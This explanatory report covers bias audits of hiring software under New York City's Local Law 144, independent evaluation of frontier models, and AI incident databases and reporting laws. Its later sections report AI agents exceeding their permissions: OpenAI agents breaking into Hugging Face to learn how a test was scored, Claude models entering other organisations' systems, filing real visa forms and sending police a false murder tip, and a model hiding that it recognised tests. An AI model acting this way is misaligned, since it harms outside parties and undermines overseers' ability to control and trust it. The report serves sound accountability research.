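Even an explanation that helps people catch mistakes covers only one decision at a time. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applications, and every woman it rejects gets a letter giving a true reason, such as a two-year gap in her work history. Each letter may look fair. Only someone who compares all the applications can discover that women have more of these gaps, that the software therefore rejects more women, and that people with gaps do the job just as well.

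An audit can make that comparison. In an audit, the system's maker or someone independent examines the system against stated criteria. Each woman still needs the letter if she wants to dispute her own rejection.

### From scope to follow-up

Two papers from 2020 shaped much of the later work on AI audits. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems, borrowing from aerospace, medicine and finance. They wanted auditors to examine a system before its release, because outsiders usually see it only afterwards, when it may already have harmed someone. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and colleagues asked how outsiders could check what developers claim about their systems. They proposed a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for third-party audits.

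An auditor of the hiring software would first decide which version of the software, which jobs and which stage of hiring to examine. The same ranking may do little harm if recruiters read every application, but a lot if they read only the top 20.

The auditor and the employer should then write down the criteria before anyone sees a result. They might decide that the software must select women at nearly the same rate as men, or that its ranking must predict how well people do the job. If they wait until the results are in, the employer can pick a criterion that the software happens to meet.

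The auditor also needs access to the software, the recruiters who use it, and past applications. Depending on the criteria, the auditor could compare selection rates, submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, or compare the software's ranking with people's later performance. The last test is the hardest, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

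The report should describe all of this, including any tests the auditor wanted to run but couldn't. The employer then makes someone responsible for fixing each fault by a set date. The auditor tests the software again after the fixes, because a change that helps one group can make the results worse for another. The vendor may also change the software later, so the results apply only to the version the auditor tested.

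### Who audits, and with what access

A company's own auditors can see its code and data and can stop a release, but they work for the company they are auditing, and it can keep their report private. Independent auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they usually depend on the company for access and often for their fee.

Some auditors test a company's system without asking for permission. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photos, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament. The programs were wrong about 21 to 35% of the darker-skinned women and less than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the three companies had released new versions, and the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 2%, 4% and 17%. Two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon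 and Kairos, had error rates of 31% and 23%. The companies were not chosen at random, but the contrast suggests that publishing the first audit led to the improvements.

Buolamwini and Gebru could do this with access only to outputs, because anyone could submit a photo. Auditors with more access can find other kinds of faults.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
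| Outputs only | Enter test cases and compare the results | The cause of a fault, and faults that no test case triggers |
| The model itself | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and read the model's internal activity | Faults in the data, and in how people use the output |
| Training data and internal documents | Find missing groups, wrong labels, and tests the developer ran but did not publish | Faults that appear only in use |

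Companies often refuse to open a model to auditors because a competitor could copy it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that Stephen Casper and colleagues suggested. The company keeps the model on its own computers, and the auditor can run any test through a remote connection but cannot see or copy the weights. This protects the company's secrets about as well as selling access to customers does, so secrecy alone is a weak reason to limit auditors to the model's outputs.

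### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to make bias audits of commercial hiring software compulsory. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

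The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor has to calculate

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

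Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for the 14 combinations of these with sex, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in the example, at 0.67, is well below that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance to employers states that the law requires no particular action whatever the result. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

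*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how the law is supposed to work without setting a pass mark. Job seekers are meant to read the audits and avoid employers whose tools discriminate, which gives employers and vendors a reason to switch to fairer ones. This can work only if the audits measure the right thing and job seekers can find them.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

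The first omission is the margin of error, which the law doesn't require auditors to publish. With 200 men and 150 women, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.67 is about 0.45 to 0.98. The tool may treat women much worse than the ratio indicates, or it may meet the four-fifths rule. If 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women succeeded, the ratio would also be 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.89.

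The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 and be useless. A tool that selects fewer women might be checking for a licence that the job requires and fewer women hold. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection that forces employers to answer this question. If that protection weakens, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio.

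The impact ratio, which compares two groups' selection rates, can be close to 1 even when their rejection rates differ greatly. If a tool rejects 1% of men and 3% of women, the ratio is 0.97 / 0.99 = 0.98, but women are three times as likely to be rejected.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can be misleading because few employers would interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

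Some applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor has to leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants are missing from the data, and a group has *a* known applicants of whom the tool selected *s*, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*)  and  (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people in the example applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 30 / 200, or 15%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 80 / 200, or 40%. Dividing these rates by the men's 30% gives impact ratios of 0.5 and 1.33, so the published 0.67 could be far off in either direction. Such extremes are unlikely, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, but an auditor could report them next to the ratio with almost no extra work.

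The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool can have excellent ratios in its audit even if it rejects almost everyone over 50 or everyone with a speech impairment.

### What employers published

About five months after the city began enforcing the law, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

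This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent their notices by email. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply to it, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has violated the law.

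They also point out that an employer may have good financial reasons to publish nothing. At $1,500 a day, the fines for one violation come to at most $547,500 a year, while an audit with low ratios could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. Employers whose audits turn out well have less to lose by publishing them. The published audits are therefore probably not a fair sample and may make hiring software look better than it is.

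Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and had found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low and they fell at random, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly in a small group. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women,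 which gave them a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected 8, their ratio would have been 0.90.

However, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-white applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

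Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants were the majority. In the audits that reported how many such applicants there were, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest.

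The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, but the city set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors made up applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator, so the ratios they calculated have no connection to how the tool treats people.

Even audits of real applicants often revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets vendors pool data from several employers. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably contain results from the same analysis. A person applying to JetBlue can't tell how many of the applicants in its audit had applied there. An employer that interviews only the top 5% of applicants may treat groups very differently from one that interviews the top half, but the pooled ratio will be the same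 for both.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. Under the law's definition, an impact ratio can't be greater than 1, because the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even some for which data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

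Their ten recommendations include a public register of audits, a standard format, better access for auditors, and fines that the city visibly imposes. Employers would also have to register an audit before using a tool. A register would make audits easy to find, but null compliance would remain as long as employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city could reduce null compliance by requiring every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses, even if the employer believes it doesn't need an audit.

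### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, was poorly prepared to do so. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. The department took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

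A low number of complaints is reassuring only if applicants can recognise a violation and know where to report it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the department's work up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

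The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. But employers have little reason to worry if the department overlooks 16 of 17 issues worth investigating.

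The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to get technical help and to check whether employers renew their audits every year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

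The audit requirement did not change in 2026. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't amend the audit rules. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the same duties for employers.

The department has changed more than the law has. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. Levine previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a speech in which he emphasised enforcing existing laws. The department turned down a few of the Comptroller's recommendations before Levine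 took over, so it may reconsider them. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. However, its alert is mainly about prices, subscriptions and other consumer matters, and the new approach may not reach hiring software soon.

From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people about such tools and the data they use but, unlike New York, will not require audits. According to Cunningham and Witt, courts there may consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues for discrimination. This gives employers a reason to run honest tests, though applicants may see the results only if they go to court.

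### Auditing the most capable models

An auditor can count the people a hiring tool selects, but a large language model does thousands of different tasks. Governments also want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or would work around its operators' restrictions. Auditors therefore try to provoke dangerous behaviour, attack the model's safeguards, and examine the developer's procedures, such as the rules on who can stop a release.

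An auditor who can see only a model's outputs may not know when it has recognised a test, because the model may behave better than it otherwise would without mentioning the test. By reading Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity, which such an auditor can't do, Anthropic noticed that the model was recognising tests without saying so.

The evaluator METR got somewhat more access when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. The answers helped METR judge whether the reasoning was informative, but METR had to trust that they were accurate. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this and noted that it was not true of its other reports. The approval requirement may not have been meant to hide problems, since developers have good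 reasons to keep some details secret, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard. But readers can't know what the report would have contained if OpenAI hadn't had to approve it.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by agreeing in advance that the developer may remove only certain kinds of information, and that the report will mark where it has done so. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar arrangement for the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. They may remove confidential passages from the public version, but must give regulators the full report and their reasons for the cuts.

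Fees also put pressure on auditors, because an auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it. METR has generally tested models without taking payment from their developers, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute use public money, while commercial evaluators may charge the developer.

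The best evidence on what makes audits reliable comes from factories. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

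The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a language model, which two honest auditors may assess differently. Still, a government could copy the whole arrangement by charging developers a fee, assigning auditors itself and checking some of their work.

So far, lawmakers have been more willing to ask for information about audits than to require them. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire independent auditors every year. The state's 2025 law on such models, SB 53, instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model, but they can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. Companies that sign the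 EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

The second exception reflects the fact that few people outside the large developers know how to test these models, and many of those who do used to work for one. Brundage, whose 2020 paper called for a task force on auditing, founded an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of the leading developers. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the limited outside testing that developers already arrange, and the highest would be strict enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. Stating the level would help readers, since "independently audited" can now mean anything from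 a few days with a chatbot to months inside a company.

New York City may go further than California. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported in September on a package of bills whose sponsors say they don't want to stifle innovation. One bill, Introduction 2602, would require a third party to validate an AI system before anyone may sell or use it. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the bill doesn't separate risky systems from harmless ones and would amount to requiring advance approval. The Chamber wants to limit the requirement to high-risk uses and let companies assess and document the risks instead of waiting for approval.

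Tomkowitz also complains that several of the bills would bind companies to standards that nobody has written yet. The city's experience with hiring tools supports this complaint. The city required audits of those tools without setting standards for test data, and some auditors used random numbers. If the Council passes the new bill before anyone defines what a validator must test, developers could buy equally meaningless validations for much more powerful systems.

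### Whether a published audit changes trust

There seems to be little direct evidence on how published audits affect public trust. Gerchick and colleagues studied the documents rather than their readers. Wright and colleagues concluded that Local Law 144 did little for ordinary job seekers because the audits were hard to find and hard to use. An audit that people never see can hardly change their trust in the employer.

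The closest evidence is about certificates, which raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. A published audit could have the same effect if readers notice only that an audit took place. Journalists encouraged this when the New York law took effect by reporting that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law did not require.

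Researchers could test this by showing three groups of job seekers the same employer with no audit, a good audit, or a bad audit in which people like them have an impact ratio of 0.5. If the bad audit raises trust as much as the good one, people are responding to the word "audit", and their extra trust is unwarranted by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues. A fourth group could see excellent ratios that the auditor calculated from random numbers, with a note on the source of the data. Many readers would probably miss the note, so someone trained to understand such notes has to check audits before the public relies on them.

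## Recording and publishing incidents

An auditor can test only one version of a system, and only for faults someone has thought of. Once people start using the system, it may fail in other ways. An incident database records events, called incidents, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People can learn from it without understanding how the systems work. A hospital buying a scan-reading program, for example, can look up how similar programs have failed elsewhere and test the new one for the same faults. It is much harder to learn from a database how often such failures happen.

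### From a news story to a published entry

The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, is a public collection of reports on harms and near harms from AI systems in use. It was inspired by similar databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news articles.

Suppose that in May 2023 someone reads a newspaper story about *Mata v. Avianca*, the case in which lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. She can submit just the link or fill in the details herself, and the editors handle detailed reports first. An editor checks whether the database already has an entry on the case and, if so, adds the story to it. Otherwise, the editor decides whether the story describes an incident, then looks for the facts a new entry needs.

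The lawyers filed their brief in March but the story appeared in late May, so the editor has to find the earlier date. The entry also has to name the system's developer (OpenAI), its users (the lawyers) and those it harmed, such as the lawyers' client. In an interview on the AI Incident Database website, one editor says this research is time-consuming and that some articles cover several harms at once. Editors then publish each entry with a summary and links to the reports. In *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, Schwartz (2022) announced a form that lets the organisations involved add their own account.

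The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of an incident, partly because experts disagree about what counts as AI. Its editors instead follow a set of rules that grows as new cases come up. By late 2022, for example, they had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. They had not yet accepted these as incidents because they were waiting for a known case of the software misidentifying someone. One could object that such a system harms the people it watches even when it identifies them correctly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 entries and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable.

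In May 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The OECD also runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.

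The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. It is meant for governments, so that a report filed in Japan can be compared with one filed in France.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | OECD reporting framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Harms and near harms, under rules that editors extend | Harms under the fixed definition, and hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | Harms under the fixed definition, adapted to national law |
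| Sources | Reports that anyone can submit, mostly from the English-language press | International news outlets | Whatever each government collects |
| Who decides | Human editors | Software | Each government |
| Size | More than 750 incidents in 2024 and over 1,000 by 2025 | Thousands of news events | None, because it is a form and not a collection |

The monitor is larger mainly because software can read more news than volunteers can. Neither total is an estimate of how many failures have happened.

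### Why counts mislead

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

If reports of AI incidents double while use of AI triples, the number of reports per use falls by a third, though a newspaper could still truthfully say that reported incidents have doubled. The fall reflects a real drop in the incident rate only if the database still records the same share of incidents. If that share has halved, perhaps because journalists have lost interest, actual incidents have quadrupled and their rate per use has risen by a third.

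Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates per flight or per hour flown. For most AI systems, nobody outside the company knows how often people use them for a given task, and nobody knows what share of incidents a database records.

That share also differs greatly between kinds of incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record, and get the record to a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Suppose a chatbot's shocking answer passes each filter 90% of the time, and a wrong decision by a benefits office's software passes each one 50% of the time. The chance of reaching the database is then 0.9⁶, or 53%, for the answer and 0.5⁶, or 1.6%,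 for the decision. If the two were equally common, the database would contain about 34 shocking answers for every wrong decision.

Which AI incidents get recorded depends largely on press coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the AI Incident Database, and that nearly all of those come from English-language media. The number of articles attached to an entry doesn't show how much attention the incident got, because a single prolific submitter often adds most of them. One such submitter said they stopped submitting articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

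Company rankings are therefore hard to interpret. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla was the most common deployer in the AI Incident Database, with 39 incidents, ahead of Facebook with 36 and OpenAI with 20. But Tesla's cars drive on public roads, where a crash is easy to see, and reporters follow the company closely. In another collection, 47% of incidents came from the United States and 6% from China, which surely reflects who reports them more than where they happen.

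Duplicates distort the totals too. If two newspapers cover the same event weeks apart, software may count it twice. The opposite mistake is to count many events as one. Since *Mata v. Avianca*, courts around the world have dealt with hundreds of filings that contained invented citations. A database could list each as an incident or treat them all as one continuing problem, and its total would differ by hundreds depending on which it did.

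The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares show what the media pay attention to, but a falling share doesn't mean that a risk has declined. If reports about privacy rise from 50 out of 100 to 60 out of 200, their share falls from 50% to 30%, even though there are more of them.

An incident database is more reliable as evidence that a failure *can* happen than as evidence of what caused it. One well-documented case of an AI system inventing a citation is enough reason for a law firm to check every citation. But even a good entry may not help much in finding the cause, because outsiders usually have to guess. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. Based on public reports, researchers attributed the insults to bias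 in the chatbot's data. The developer's own records would be better evidence, but they are rarely public.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

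The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report dangerous situations and mistakes, including their own. They send the reports to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes names and other identifying details. The regulator has promised not to use the reports against the people who file them, except for crimes and accidents. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for anyone who reported the event within ten days.

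Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports, warn the responsible organisations about urgent dangers and publish anonymised versions. A separate agency investigates crashes. It can demand evidence and publish its findings without the airline's approval.

| | US aviation | AI in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | People who were there, including those who made the mistake | Mostly journalists and companies |
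| What protection they have | Anonymity, and usually no penalty | Protection from retaliation for some employees in California; companies may face lawsuits |
| Who analyses the reports | Independent experts with access to the reporter | Database editors who work from news stories, or the company's own staff |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from dangerous industries. It covers, among other things, whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine compulsory reports with voluntary ones. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (January 2025), from the advocacy group ARI, proposed a confidential system that the US standards agency NIST might run. Like NASA, NIST doesn't punish anyone. ARI also wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers, because of concern that AI companies were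 stopping their staff from speaking out. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes adding compulsory reports, reports from ordinary citizens and an agency to investigate incidents.

These proposals would help with incidents that someone has noticed. A pilot usually knows when she has nearly hit a mountain, but an engineer at an AI company may not know what a model did in one of millions of test runs, and a loan applicant may not know that a model was involved in refusing her. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report hazards, because their own safety is at risk.

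If a confidential database hides which product failed, developers can still learn from the failure, but a hospital can't use the database to choose between two vendors. A confidential system for near misses could exist alongside public reports of actual harm, as it does in aviation. Neither would show how often incidents happen. NASA warns that its aviation reports can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them.

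### What the law requires

The European Union and two American states have laws that make some reports compulsory.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing by default |
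| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | Nothing by default |
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | From 2027, an anonymised annual summary |
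| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | An annual report from a new state office |

Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the main rules for many high-risk systems, which complicates the dates for Article 73, as it does for Article 86 on explanations. The duty for general-purpose models in Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

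California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that RAISE has a short 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but, unlike most of the rules the paper compares, doesn't protect whistleblowers.

The thresholds for compulsory reports are high. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's computers. California officials said this did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's rules covered this incident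 but may not cover future ones.

GovAI, a research organisation, wants the laws to cover near misses and anything a model does during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which records developers must keep. Finally, it recommends trials of "safe harbor" protections for companies that report early and candidly, similar to those for pilots in aviation.

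Including near misses could produce far more reports than a small state office can read, because developers run models through a great many tests. A legislature could limit the number by requiring a report whenever a model gets into a real system outside the company without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That rule would have covered the July break-in.

The United States has no federal law requiring AI incident reporting, but the government has begun to ask for more of it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still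 described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform broken into in July, was the first to tell the public. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had got into its computers. It said it had informed the police and did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

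OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's timeline. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which on 20 July connected OpenAI's own agents to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. One of its teams had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

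OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in within about a day of learning of it, which is fast. But the company took about a week to find out, and Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI's alert concerned activity on its own systems, so it might have traced the break-in even if Hugging Face had stayed silent, though nobody can tell how long that would have taken.

The first disclosure contained little detail. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, the head of CSET, asking OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR published a separate 91-page report. METR's report greatly changed the public picture of the incident, which was much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*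 (2026). METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, whereas early accounts described them as stealing the answers.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and to more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

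Under these terms, METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, or whether its planned fixes would work. These are some of the most important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI. So outsiders have only OpenAI's word on why the warning signs in May led to nothing. They can check more about the attack itself, because Hugging Face had its own logs and published a technical account in July. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini found Hugging Face's account more specific than OpenAI's, which also omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

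METR stands by its conclusions but admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in also affected its judgement while drafting the report. Crash investigators don't have this worry, because airlines can't refuse them. In July, as The Decoder reported, METR had proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. That would be an improvement, but investigators will still depend on being invited back if the arrangement remains voluntary.

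### The false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how hard it can be for a company to find its own incidents. After searching about 141,000 records of test runs, it reported on 30 July that Claude had got into other organisations' systems in three cases during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR and which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

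An outside investigation led to a discovery before the investigators had read anything. This also shows why an outsider shouldn't rely heavily on a first count of incidents, even one made honestly.

In October, Anthropic published a report on less serious cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of them, Claude submitted forms on real websites that it should not have submitted. In one case, which Hoefer describes, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The government processed none of them.

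In another case, a Claude model sent a message through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), but the model had no such information. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites local reporting that the tip arrived on 18 July and that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the day Anthropic told the police, 81 days after the tip.

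| | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it happened | Mainly 11 to 13 July | 18 July |
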